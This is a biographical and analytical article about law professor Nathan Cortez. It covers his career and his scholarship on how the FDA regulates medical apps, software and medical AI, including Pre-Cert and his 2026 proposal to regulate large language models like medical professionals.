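# Nathan Cortez: legal career and work on the FDA, digital health and medical AI

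## Education, law practice and posts at SMU

Nathan Cortez is a law professor at Southern Methodist University's (SMU) Dedman School of Law in Dallas. He writes about health law, administrative law (the rules on what government agencies may do and how) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, medical devices and other products. People who follow medical AI read him because he took up the subject early and approached it from the regulator's perspective. He was giving talks on medical apps in 2012 and writing about machine learning in medicine by 2016. "Chat M.D.", a 59-page article from June 2026, covers large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language.

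SMU's profile page, *Nathan Cortez*, calls him "one of the world's leading legal scholars on medical device regulation", particularly for devices that rely on AI. Universities promote their own professors, and the American Law Institute's page, also titled *Nathan Cortez*, has the same sentence word for word, so it isn't a second opinion. His career and choice of co-authors are better evidence of his standing.

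### From Arnold & Porter to SMU

Cortez earned a B.A. in philosophy, politics and economics from the University of Pennsylvania in 1999 and a J.D., the standard US law degree, from Stanford in 2002. These dates come from his July 2026 CV, SMU's *Nathan Cortez*. From 2002 to 2007 he was an associate in the pharmaceutical, health care and biotech practice of Arnold & Porter, a Washington law firm. He advised clients on FDA enforcement, health care fraud, privacy, and the rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older people and people with low incomes. He also represented clients in lawsuits, corporate deals, and congressional investigations and hearings.

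Cortez first learned FDA law from the companies' side. In 2006 he published an article with William Vodra and David Korn on how the FDA regulates press releases, and in 2007 a paper with Robert Litt on criminal cases over "off-label" promotion, the marketing of a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved. He has continued to write about what companies may say about their products, though not always from their side. In 2016, for example, he published "The Statutory Case Against Off-Label Promotion".

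He began teaching in the fall of 2006 as a visiting assistant professor at Rutgers University's law school in Camden, and joined SMU in 2007. He became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2015, and served as associate dean for research from 2013 to 2019.

When Cortez became a full professor, he also became the first holder of the Adelfa Botello Callejo professorship in leadership and Latino studies. According to SMU, Callejo was the first Hispanic woman to graduate from its law school, in 1961, and the first to practice law in Dallas. She and her husband William, also a graduate of the school, pledged $1 million in 2004 to fund the professorship. Its field has little to do with the FDA, but it is related to Cortez's work on immigration. He published on state and local immigration laws in 2008 and spoke often between 2009 and 2012 about immigrants' access to health care.

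Since 2022 Cortez has also co-directed SMU's Tsai Center for Law, Science and Innovation, which began with a gift that SMU put at $3.125 million. The center studies how law affects scientific research and the sale of new technologies, and how those technologies affect ethics, business and government. His fellow co-director, Meghan Ryan, works on criminal law and science, and the founding co-director, David O. Taylor, works on patents. According to SMU's *Professors Nathan Cortez and Meghan Ryan named as co-directors*, Cortez was chosen because the center wanted to do more on health care innovation and its legal and ethical consequences. This wider focus led to a program in May 2025, listed in SMU's *Tsai Center for Law, Science and Innovation*, comparing how the United States and Brazil regulate medical AI.

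The American Law Institute elected Cortez a member in 2024. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, best known for its Restatements, which are summaries of the common law that courts often cite. He became a fellow of the American Bar Foundation in 2025. He has also consulted for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure.

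Cortez is a co-applicant, not a leader, on two medical AI projects funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR). Colleen Flood, now dean of law at Queen's University in Ontario, led one of them, "Machine M.D.", from 2021 to 2025. It aimed to find policy options for governing AI in Canadian health care through case studies and comparison with other countries, according to Queen's University's *Machine MD*. Cortez co-wrote the case study on the "OR Black Box", which records what happens in an operating room, roughly like a flight recorder in a cockpit. He had already written about the device in 2019. Davidson, Nunnelley and colleagues (2023), in *Machine MD*, published the case study with CIFAR, a Canadian research institute.

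The newer project runs from 2026 to 2030 and deals only with medical device law. Queen's University's *CIHR funds Law Dean for global project on safe health AI regulation* lists a budget of $355,724 and describes a comparison of seven jurisdictions: Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia, Brazil and Nigeria. The team plans to draft model laws and keep a public online record of safety problems and regulators' responses. University of Ottawa's *Optimizing regulation for medical AI* describes the problem behind the project, which is that AI systems can change after approval, get worse over time, and behave differently from one hospital to the next. Device law has mostly been based on the assumption that a product stays the same after review.

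### Courses, books and co-authors

At SMU, Cortez teaches administrative law, food and drug law, health law and legislation, including the first-year course on legislation and regulation. He also teaches comparative health law and has taught a version of that course at Oxford.

Both of his teaching books grew out of these subjects. *Food and Drug Law: Cases and Materials* is a casebook, the kind of edited collection that US law students use to learn a field. The senior names on it are Peter Barton Hutt and Richard Merrill, both former chief counsels of the FDA, and the others are Lewis Grossman, Erika Lietzan, Patricia Zettler and Cortez. Its publisher, West Academic, dates the fifth edition to August 2022. The book includes warning letters, guidance documents and congressional hearings as well as court decisions, because so much of FDA law takes shape outside the courts. The fifth edition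 also covers eight years of new developments, including what the publisher calls a "flood of new mobile and digital devices". An updated and abridged version is due in 2027.

The other book is *Readings in Comparative Health Law and Bioethics*, on how different countries finance care, protect patients' rights, and regulate matters such as abortion and research on human subjects. The third edition (Cortez, Cohen and Jost, 2020) added more countries from Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. SMU's profile page dates this edition to 2019 in one place and 2020 in another, but the publisher, Carolina Academic Press, gives 2020.

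The Cohen of that book is I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who directs the Petrie-Flom Center, a research center on health law and bioethics. His interests closely match Cortez's, including medical tourism, mobile health and medical AI. Harvard Law School's *Glenn Cohen* lists him as one of three editors-in-chief of the peer-reviewed *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, which published "Chat M.D." Cohen and Cortez wrote a 2014 article on mobile health in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard Medical School professor with degrees in medicine and law. Kesselheim founded PORTAL, a research program on drugs, devices and their regulation, which Harvard Medical School's *Aaron Seth Kesselheim* describes as among the largest independent academic centers in its field.

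Zettler, of Ohio State University, was a lawyer in the FDA chief counsel's office before she became an academic. She returned to government from November 2023 to January 2025 as the deputy general counsel who handled FDA matters at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, according to Ohio State University's *Patricia J. Zettler*. She and Cortez have since written about the FDA's troubles in medical journals, including a January 2026 piece with Lewis Grossman. Grossman has taught at American University since 1997 and holds a doctorate in history as well as a law degree, according to American University's *Lewis Grossman*.

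Cortez wrote "Who Regulates Abortion Now?" (2025) for the *Iowa Law Review* with Joanna Grossman, who holds a chair in women and the law at SMU. In 2023, he and Grossman joined another SMU professor, Seema Mohapatra, in a column attacking a federal judge's order against the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. They accused the judge of manipulating law, science and language.

### Patients who travel for care

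Before he wrote about software, Cortez studied patients who go abroad for treatment. In 2014, BlogTalkRadio introduced an interview with him about apps by still calling him one of the world's leading legal scholars on medical tourism, nearly the words that SMU now uses about his work on devices. He began with "Patients Without Borders" (2008), on the emerging global market for patients, and then examined the legal dangers in "Recalibrating the Legal Risks of Cross-Border Health Care" (2010). A surgeon in Dallas needs a Texas license, which the state can take away, but Texas has no such power over a surgeon in Monterrey. A patient who comes home injured may find that a US court has no power over the foreign hospital, and that a suit in the hospital's own country is slow or pays little. Cortez also looked for remedies abroad, and in 2011 considered India's consumer dispute forums as a possible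 model for malpractice claims in developing countries. "Embracing the New Geography of Health Care", published the same year, proposed using care abroad to cover people whom the US health reform of 2010 had left without insurance. He presented the idea that October as "A Novel Way to Cover Uninsured Immigrants?", so immigrants were at least a large part of the group he had in mind. Patients who got cheaper surgery abroad under this proposal would also take on the legal risks he had described in 2010.

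### When an app is a medical device

A large part of Cortez's work since 2012 has been on apps and medical AI. It concerns how the FDA's rules for products apply to software that gives medical advice, which is part of the work of doctors, who are regulated through state licenses.

In 2026, the FDA authorized UpDoc, a program for people with type 2 diabetes. According to *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*, a blog post by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the patient submits information and the software, which connects to the clinic's electronic records, produces a treatment plan within limits that clinicians have set. Its maker describes it as the first software device to give patients direct use of an LLM for managing medication. A nurse or doctor who adjusted the same dose would need a state license but, unlike UpDoc, would not need FDA authorization.

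The reason is that US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose. A product, including software, is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and it does not work mainly by chemical action. The maker's claims are the usual evidence of purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software such as an app that encourages people to walk more and eat better, with no reference to any disease. It also excluded some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the program. UpDoc could not easily use either exclusion because it deals with a disease and addresses the patient.

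The FDA's premarket review takes place before a device is sold, and how demanding it is depends on the device's risk. Most low-risk devices don't need it. A medium-risk device usually needs "clearance", for which the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. A new kind of device with no equivalent on the market can use a separate route called De Novo. High-risk devices need "approval", which requires evidence, often from clinical trials, that they are safe and effective. Hooper Lundy's post uses both terms for UpDoc, although they are different decisions. Clearance seems more likely, because the post says the software builds on tools the FDA had already authorized.

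Postmarket oversight begins when the product is on sale. An update might, for example, lead UpDoc to recommend doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys. A maker that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must report it to the FDA, generally within 30 days. The agency can then inspect the firm, send a warning letter, press for a recall or go to court. All of this happens after someone has been harmed, and only if someone notices. A patient who falls ill from a wrong dose may never suspect the app. Review before sale avoids that problem, but it delays useful products and examines a version of the software that the maker may replace within months. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* (2019), Cortez described an agency starting to move its scrutiny of digital products from before sale to after it.

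How the FDA announces such a move matters nearly as much as the move. To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final text, which can take years. The rule then has the force of law. A guidance document only states how the agency interprets the law or plans to act. The FDA often invites comments on guidance too, but a firm may ignore the document and satisfy the statute in some other way, and in court the agency would have to prove a breach of the statute or of a rule. The FDA has also used guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain low-risk apps, even where they meet the definition of a device.

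Guidance lets the FDA change policy quickly. On January 6, 2026, the agency revised two guidance documents on digital health without a new statute or rule. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, both revisions let more products go on sale without premarket review. That is welcome for a company deciding whether to build the next UpDoc, but not very secure, since a later commissioner could withdraw the documents about as quickly.

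## Medical apps and software, 2012 to 2016

Cortez thought the FDA had relied on guidance for far too long to regulate software. In 2014, seven years after the first iPhone, he published two law review articles on the subject and a shorter piece in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He agreed with many commentators that the medical software industry was promising, but while they feared that the FDA would stifle it, he argued that it would last only if the FDA checked its products more firmly than the agency seemed willing to.

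### Six kinds of app

About 97,000 health apps were on the market in 2013. In *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014), Cortez sorted them by function, because the FDA's authority over an app largely depends on what it does.

| Kind of app | Example | Position under FDA law |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors link a phone to a regulated device or its data | Mobile MIM, for viewing CT and MRI scans | Usually a device |
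| Replicators turn the phone itself into an instrument | AliveCor's phone case, with two electrodes that record a heartbeat | Usually a device |
| Automators and customizers apply formulas to a patient's own data | Caracal Diagnosis, which lists possible illnesses for the symptoms entered | Often a device, but with unclear limits |
| Informers and educators replace books and flash cards | The *Merck Manual* as an app | Outside FDA authority, like the printed book |
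| Administrators do office work | Apps that find insurance billing codes | Outside, unless they take on clinical tasks |
| Loggers and trackers record habits | Calorie counters | Outside for general wellness, uncertain for a specific disease |

In 2011, Mobile MIM became the first imaging app that the FDA cleared. Its maker had put it on Apple's app store before clearance, and the FDA told the company to take it down. Review then took two and a half years and cost roughly $150,000. Radiologists normally read scans on large screens in dim rooms, and the agency worried that a doctor reading one outdoors might miss something, so the company added a feature that detects poor lighting. Cortez considered the case a warning, because a small developer might not survive such a delay, but also a success, because the review made the app safer.

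Apps can also move between categories, because software is easy to change. A scheduling app, for example, might add a questionnaire and begin to flag patients for tests. Automators were the most difficult category. When Cortez entered "chest pain" and "lightheadedness" into Caracal, it returned 119 possible diagnoses and marked 15 as highly probable. Its terms made users solely responsible for what they did next.

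The FDA explained its approach to medical apps in a draft guidance document in July 2011 and a final version in September 2013. It would regulate apps that plainly worked as medical devices and ignore those that plainly did not, such as textbooks and billing tools. A middle group of apps counted as devices, but the FDA chose to leave them alone. Cortez objected that the agency had put off decisions on some of the most ambitious products, including all-in-one diagnostic apps. The FDA also "strongly" recommended that makers of apps in the middle group follow its quality rules for device design and manufacture, even though those rules might not apply to them.

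### What the apps promised

Enthusiasts expected apps to improve care, lower its cost and make patients less dependent on doctors. Cortez collected evidence that the quality of apps was poor. One study of 47 apps for quitting smoking found that they followed very few clinical guidelines. Reporters at the New England Center for Investigative Reporting examined 1,500 paid apps and found 331 that claimed to treat or cure a medical problem. Almost half of those relied on the phone's light, sound or vibration. The iSAD Lamp app, for example, told people with seasonal depression to use an iPhone screen at full brightness, which gives at most 200 lux, although light therapy for the condition requires 2,000.

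A 2008 study estimated that remote monitoring of four chronic conditions would save $197 billion over 25 years. Cortez pointed out that such forecasts depend on the products working, and he expected some apps to save money and others to waste it. He was more hopeful about access to care, because remote consultations had already helped rural patients. But he noted that Google Health and other ventures had made similar promises and failed.

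Pfizer voluntarily withdrew a rheumatology calculator app in 2011 because it computed incorrectly, and Sanofi Aventis voluntarily recalled a diabetes app in 2012 because it could miscalculate insulin doses. The FDA did not send its first regulatory letter to an app company until May 2013. The letter concerned a urine-testing app and was titled "It Has Come to Our Attention Letter".

### The radiation machines and the 1987 draft policy

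Cortez bases his case against the FDA's approach to apps on the agency's earlier experience with software. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine for treating cancer, was the first controlled mainly by software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave patients in the United States and Canada up to 100 times the prescribed dose, and several died. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had removed the hardware safeguards of earlier models because it trusted the software. Typing too fast could cause an error. The screen showed messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54", which the manual did not explain, and operators saw faults every day and learned to carry on. When patients complained of burns, technicians and the manufacturer thought an overdose was impossible. The FDA had cleared the machine as equivalent to an existing product, despite its new dependence on software.

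The FDA published a draft policy on software in 1987 and updated it in 1989. The agency wanted to apply the least control that would reasonably assure safety. It would exempt programs that left time for "competent human intervention", meaning a clinician could judge the output before it affected a patient. The FDA would be more concerned about a program that prompted a nurse to inject a drug immediately than one that suggested a schedule of doses well in advance.

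The FDA never finalized the draft, and withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it. The agency later explained that software had become too varied for a single policy. Lawyers kept using the withdrawn draft to advise clients because they had no other concrete guidance. Cortez thought the app guidance of 2011 and 2013 repeated the mistake of 1987. He wanted a "feedback loop" in which the FDA would examine its past failures with software, update old guidance and enforce whatever principles it announced.

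The FDA had some binding rules. Its 1996 quality rule covered how companies design devices and check their software, and a 2011 rule covered systems that store or display device data. Cortez thought that the quality rule left companies a great deal of discretion and that the data rule dealt with products that posed little risk.

He also argued that the old failures had returned. A *New York Times* investigation found 621 radiation mistakes in New York State between 2001 and 2008. At a Brooklyn hospital, a breast cancer patient received three and a half times her prescribed dose in each of 27 sessions, while the screen displayed a warning that a metal wedge for shaping the beam was not in place. These cases support Cortez's point about "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine even when they suspect a fault, but they are weaker evidence against guidance. The Brooklyn software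 gave the correct warning, and in 50 of the New York cases patients received radiation intended for someone else. A binding rule might have required the machine to stop when the wedge was missing, but it's less clear how an FDA software rule could have prevented mix-ups between patients.

Cortez conceded that apps could not yet do harm on that scale. But he worried that medical software tends to become more common and more critical to safety, so an agency that waits for serious injuries will act late.

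### Threats and rules

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) used this history to make a general argument about agencies. The argument starts with "regulatory disruption", his term for when a new product falls within an agency's authority but fits badly with its existing rules. The agency issues a threat because it fears acting too early or writing the wrong rule. In this literature, a threat is a warning, usually in guidance or a letter, that the agency may act against a practice.

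Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, had defended this practice in "Agency Threats" (2011). He argued that binding rules and formal cases are slow, and that in a fast-moving industry the facts may change before an agency finishes either. A threat takes less work, and the agency can revise or drop it as it learns more. He thought threats were most useful when uncertainty was high.

Cortez replied that a threat can become permanent policy. Once companies have adapted to weak oversight, he argued, the agency has little reason to reconsider until a tragedy forces it to. He presented the FDA's software policy as a case that closely fit Wu's model but still failed.

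His counterexample was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also began with warnings when it dealt with the internet. In 2005 it took action against Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and that year it published principles for an open internet. In 2010 it turned the principles into binding rules. Cortez concluded that an agency may begin with threats but should soon move to something legally binding. To limit the damage from a mistaken rule, the agency can experiment with other ways of enforcing the law and with timing, such as delaying when a rule takes effect or letting it expire unless renewed.

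Other critics of Wu objected to the effect of threats on companies. Brito (2014), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, found Wu's model cases "rather remarkable". One was a set of letters from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about clothing sold as bamboo, and Brito doubted that the agency had the evidence to justify them. A company that receives such a letter may give in without testing the agency's case in court. Cortez's remedy would help with this too, because companies can challenge a binding rule in court.

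The FCC example looks less convincing now, because binding rules did not give internet companies a settled policy. In April 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC lacked authority to discipline Comcast for interfering with file-sharing, which showed that the 2005 principles carried little legal weight. But in January 2014 the same court struck down the main parts of the binding 2010 rules, which barred companies from blocking or discriminating against internet traffic. The FCC adopted stronger rules in 2015, and the court upheld them in 2016. A new majority at the FCC repealed them in 2017, another restored them in 2024, and a different appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

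The comparison still has some force, because the FCC kept losing mainly over doubts that Congress had given it the power to impose such rules on broadband providers. The FDA mostly doesn't have that problem. Its authority over medical devices is explicit, and its 1996 quality rule remained in force, with amendments, until a revised version replaced it in 2026. But that rule also gave companies the flexibility that Cortez criticized, which may be part of why it lasted. A stricter rule would have met more resistance, and it would be riskier now than in 2014, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

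### Noah and Thierer

Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, had criticized the FDA's use of guidance since the 1990s. His complaint overlaps with Cortez's, but he worried that guidance binds companies too much. A drug company that needs the FDA's approval for its next product will rarely defy the agency's "recommendations", so the FDA gets obedience without the public process or court review that a rule would bring. Cortez was more worried that guidance doesn't bind companies enough, though he too noted that few people treat it as powerless.

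Both can be right about different companies. Pfizer deals with the FDA constantly and has good reason to please it, but many app developers had never dealt with the agency. At the FDA's 2011 workshop on apps, the policy director of one industry group admitted to having only just learned of "intended use", the basic test of whether a product is a device. Guidance probably influences such a company much less, at least until the company learns what the FDA can do.

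Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who worked for many years at the free-market Mercatus Center, disagreed with Cortez more deeply. He argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and regulators step in when serious harm appears. His essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that a product is safe. The FDA's premarket review is precautionary in this sense. The Mercatus Center's *Steampunk Regulation, Medical Technology, and the IT Revolution* applies similar reasoning to medicine, citing the internet as a case where society handled fraud and identity theft as they arose while enjoying enormous benefits.

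That works best when people can see when something has gone wrong. One speaker at the 2011 workshop predicted that users would delete apps that didn't work. Yet about 11,600 people paid for AcneApp and 3,300 for Acne Pwner, which were supposed to treat acne with colored light from a phone, before the FTC charged both sellers in 2011 with making unsupported claims. The FTC needed no premarket review to do this, which supports Thierer's argument. But it fined the sellers less than $15,000 and $1,700, and at $1.99 and 99 cents a copy, each app had brought in more than its fine. Wrong insulin doses would be more serious than bad acne treatment, and harder for a user to notice.

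Thierer and Noah made general arguments, and neither seems to have replied to Cortez by name, though Cortez thanked Noah for commenting on drafts of "The Mobile Health Revolution?". Thierer later observed in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* that Congress and the agencies can't keep up with technology and that informal "soft law" is filling the gap. Cortez had described much the same trend in 2014 and considered it a failure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a different worry, that hurried law for new technologies sacrifices law's durability and equal application.

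### The *New England Journal* article and Congress

Cortez then made the argument to doctors and legislators. Harvard Law School's *Emerging mobile health technologies need FDA oversight* traces the *New England Journal* article to a seminar on mobile health at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. In his CV, Cortez (2026) lists two talks there on September 20, 2013. One covered more than three decades of FDA software regulation. The other, which he gave with Aaron Kesselheim, covered innovations without clear precedents. Kesselheim and Glenn Cohen wrote the article with Cortez.

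"FDA Regulation of Mobile Health Technologies" appeared on July 24, 2014. SMU's *Booming mobile health app market needs robust FDA oversight* gives its main figures: the FDA had cleared only about 100 of some 100,000 apps, and the market would grow from $2.4 billion in 2013 to $26 billion by 2017. "The Mobile Health Revolution?" gives 2018 as the year for the same $26 billion. Most of the apps were low-risk, as Cortez said, and many were not devices, so the gap between 100 and 100,000 doesn't measure how many apps escaped a review they needed. A better reason for concern is that an error in one popular app could affect thousands of patients before anyone detected it.

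Cortez and his co-authors asked Congress to give the FDA more money and more in-house technical staff. They also suggested a more radical change, which Fierce Healthcare's *Why FDA's role in mHealth oversight must be 'robust'* describes as a new review process for mobile health, combined with monitoring after sale. The FDA tried something similar with Pre-Cert in 2017.

Several members of Congress wanted to limit the FDA's authority over medical software. A House bill of October 22, 2013, the SOFTWARE Act, would have barred the agency from regulating apps outside a new definition of "medical software", according to Gaffney (2013), *Legislators Propose New Regulatory Definitions for Mobile Health Apps*. The bill also created "clinical" and "health" categories that would not need FDA approval. A Senate bill of 2014, the PROTECT Act, sought to take clinical software away from the agency. Cortez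 and his co-authors opposed such limits. The NCPA, a free-market think tank, argued in *Regulating Mobile Health Apps under a 38-Year-Old Law* that Congress should amend a device law written long before smartphones. The mHealth Regulatory Coalition, a business group, was less eager for change and warned against upsetting the existing system for no purpose, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article Mobile Health Apps*.

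The article led to stories within a week from *Wired*, *New York* magazine, CBS News and Politico, which Cortez lists in his CV. Most were about whether people could trust the apps on their phones. At a 2013 Harvard conference, Cortez had asked whether the FDA was equipped to regulate mobile health. He returned to that question in "Analog Agency in a Digital World" (2015), a chapter in the book from the conference.

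Congress settled part of the dispute in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act changed the definition of a medical device to exclude general wellness apps, administrative software, many electronic patient records, and programs that only store, transfer or display device data. Braceworks' *Viewpoint* describes the Act as writing many of the FDA's existing app policies into law. Cortez had wanted Congress to strengthen the FDA, but the Act narrowed the agency's authority. However, the FDA had already chosen not to regulate much of the excluded software, which Cortez had not considered dangerous.

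The exclusion for software that advises health professionals was more important. It applies only if the professional can review the basis for the advice, a condition much like the "competent human intervention" test of 1987. Cortez had called that older test "neat but facile", because people who can check a computer often don't. The Cures Act doesn't require the professional to actually check the advice. Three years later the FDA was still revising its software policies to fit the Act, according to McCarty (2019), in *FDA grappling with Cures impact on software regs as Cures 2.0 unveiled*, and was doing much of this through guidance.

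## Digital health and medical AI, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017, seven months after the Cures Act, the FDA announced Pre-Cert, a pilot program for assessing software companies as well as their individual products. Cortez had spent years criticizing the agency for regulating software through guidance, and Pre-Cert was a different approach. Within three weeks, he published his first response, "Questions About the FDA's New Framework for Digital Health", on the *Health Affairs* blog with Glenn Cohen and Nicolas Terry, a health law professor at Indiana University. His longer assessment followed in 2019.

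### Pre-Cert and the three shifts

Cortez saw three departures from the way the FDA had long treated drugs and devices. The agency would shift some scrutiny from before sale to after, look at firms as well as products, and leave part of the review to organizations outside government. The first change had a precedent, because the FDA already let some drugs go on sale early if the company kept studying them. The other two broke with roughly a century of practice, in which FDA staff reviewed products one at a time. Cortez and Matthew Herder, a Canadian health law scholar, made that point again in a chapter of *Designing Medical Device Regulations* that Cohen, Minssen and colleagues (2022) introduced.

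Under Pre-Cert, a company would first go through an "excellence appraisal" of its record on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". If it passed, it would receive one of two levels of certification. The lower level would let it sell some low-risk software without premarket review. The higher level, for companies with experience in health software, would also cover some medium-risk products. Riskier software would still go to the FDA, but for a shorter review, since the agency would already know how the company worked. After release, the company would collect data on the product's performance and share them with the agency. The FDA chose nine companies for the pilot, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the start-up Pear Therapeutics.

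Cortez thought the FDA should evaluate the experiment itself, at a minimum by comparing software from certified companies with similar software that had gone through ordinary review. He also wanted conventional monitoring and enforcement to back up any private certifier. Herder and Cortez also recount that the FDA conceded, when it announced its plans, that it might lack authority to use outside certifiers, and that in October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the agency had authority for the program.

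The pilot ended in September 2022. In its closing report, the FDA concluded that the new approach would require legislation. Under existing law it could try Pre-Cert only on products that took the De Novo route, and the nine companies supplied few of those. This supports the senators' doubts more directly than Cortez's. He had asked whether certified companies make safer software, and after five years nobody could answer that. Pear Therapeutics' bankruptcy filing in April 2023 points to another weakness in the idea, which is that a company can quickly lose the staff and habits that earned its certificate.

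### A drug review from the 1960s

Herder and Cortez found a more successful experiment in the FDA's past. Until 1962, drug companies had to show only that their products were safe. Congress then required evidence that drugs worked, but nobody had formally tested thousands of older drugs for effectiveness. The FDA lacked the staff to review them, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council. Thirty expert panels read the existing studies and rated each drug "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective" for each use. The program, the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI), covered about 3,400 drugs and lasted more than 20 years. Hundreds of products left the market, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the FDA's methods in 1973.

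In "A 'DESI' for Devices?", Herder and Cortez proposed that outside experts gather and judge evidence from the everyday use of devices. The experts would publish recommendations, from a label change to withdrawal, and the FDA would have to justify any decision to ignore them. A data network called NEST, which included more than 195 hospitals by 2019, could supply much of the evidence. Herder and Cortez acknowledge obstacles, including lawsuits, conflicts of interest and the poor record of private certification, citing Boeing's 737 Max. Software adds an obstacle that the 1960s panels never faced, since an app may go through several versions while experts are still evaluating it.

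### "Chat M.D."

LLMs make that problem worse because they accept almost any question and may answer it differently when asked again. Cortez's June 2026 article, "Chat M.D.", starts from the fact that people already use LLMs to diagnose and treat patients, although the systems have sometimes proved unreliable, unpredictable and unsafe. Cortez also lists a talk called "Large Language Medicine" in April 2024 and three presentations of "ChatMD" or related work on LLMs in primary care between February 2024 and April 2025.

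New guidelines for AI recommend hundreds of standards, such as transparency, trustworthiness and safety. Cortez objects that scholars have mostly debated which standards suit AI and have said much less about how to turn them into law. Before a regulator could enforce transparency, for example, someone would have to decide what a developer must disclose and to whom, who checks the disclosure, and what happens to a developer that refuses. A guideline can leave these questions open and still get wide agreement, which may be one reason there are so many guidelines. The objection resembles his 2014 complaint about FDA guidance, though many AI guidelines lack an agency's backing.

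His proposal draws on the ways the United States already controls the quality of medical care. He would treat LLMs like new medical professionals, who must meet minimum standards of competence and responsibility. Like products, they would also have to meet measurable standards of safety and performance. Payment rules and legal liability would reinforce both sets of standards. He aims to put LLMs on a par with the people who diagnose and treat patients.

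The two professional standards are competence and responsibility, and competence is easier to apply to software. An LLM can take the exams doctors take, and an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023. Hardly anyone took that as a reason to let it see patients, because a doctor must also complete years of supervised practice. Responsibility is harder to apply because a state board can suspend a doctor, who then loses an income and a reputation, while software has neither to lose. The duty therefore has to fall on the developer, the hospital or the clinician who relied on the answer, and each has reason to blame the others. Cortez has a chapter on this due in 2026, with the word "responsibility" in quotation marks in its title.

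The product standards cover diagnostic accuracy, which licensure mostly leaves out. No state requires doctors to show how often their diagnoses are right. A developer can test an LLM on thousands of cases before release and again after every update, and a regulator can set a maximum error rate. This is a good reason to combine the two approaches, even though it means more rules for the developer.

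The financial and legal incentives have gaps. Medicare could refuse to pay for care involving an LLM that doesn't meet the standard, and hospitals would notice at once. But no insurer pays when someone asks a chatbot about a headache at home, so payment rules do little to control the use that is hardest to supervise.

According to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026), a federal district court held in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal, so the ruling is a weak precedent. FDA review can also limit liability. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law blocks many state-law suits over devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process, though it had earlier allowed many suits over devices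 with only clearance. If regulators moved medical LLMs into the strictest category, injured patients might find it harder to sue.

### Licensing proposals and the FDA's version

Others have proposed treating medical AI like a clinician. In "Software as a Medical Practitioner" (2025), Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and Ariel Stern asked whether it was time to license AI. The title plays on the FDA's term "software as a medical device". Licensure suits a system with many uses because a license covers a field of practice and a board can narrow or revoke it. Cortez also compares medical AI to doctors but would still keep product standards.

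Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal instead want to treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device", as quoted in RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*. Patel led the FDA's digital health work during Pre-Cert and later joined Google, and Blumenthal once ran the federal government's health IT office. They argue that nobody could test every possible interaction before sale, and they describe their plan as an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. That distinction matters because a doctor who practices without a license commits an offense, but it's unclear what would happen to a developer that stayed outside a voluntary system.

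The FDA took up a similar idea on August 18, 2026, two months after "Chat M.D." appeared, in a discussion paper on generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content). The agency is considering a "competency assessment" inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Its reason is close to Patel and Blumenthal's. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency thinks generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample.

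The assessment would have two stages. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) likens the first to a medical board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well the device works for different populations. The second would check performance in conditions closer to real care. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from Cortez's former law firm, lists the options, which range from tests on past patients' data, through "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside clinicians without affecting care, to full clinical studies. The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

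The FDA also has to decide how well an AI device must perform. It suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The median is a low bar in one respect, since about half of clinicians do no better. A widely used device would also repeat its errors with far more patients than any one clinician sees.

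Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the two stages "essentially describe verification and validation", which device makers already carry out. On that reading, the FDA is using terms from medical training to describe a fairly ordinary product review. Cortez's plan asks for considerably more than the FDA, which proposes no board that could discipline a developer and whose remit doesn't cover payment or liability.

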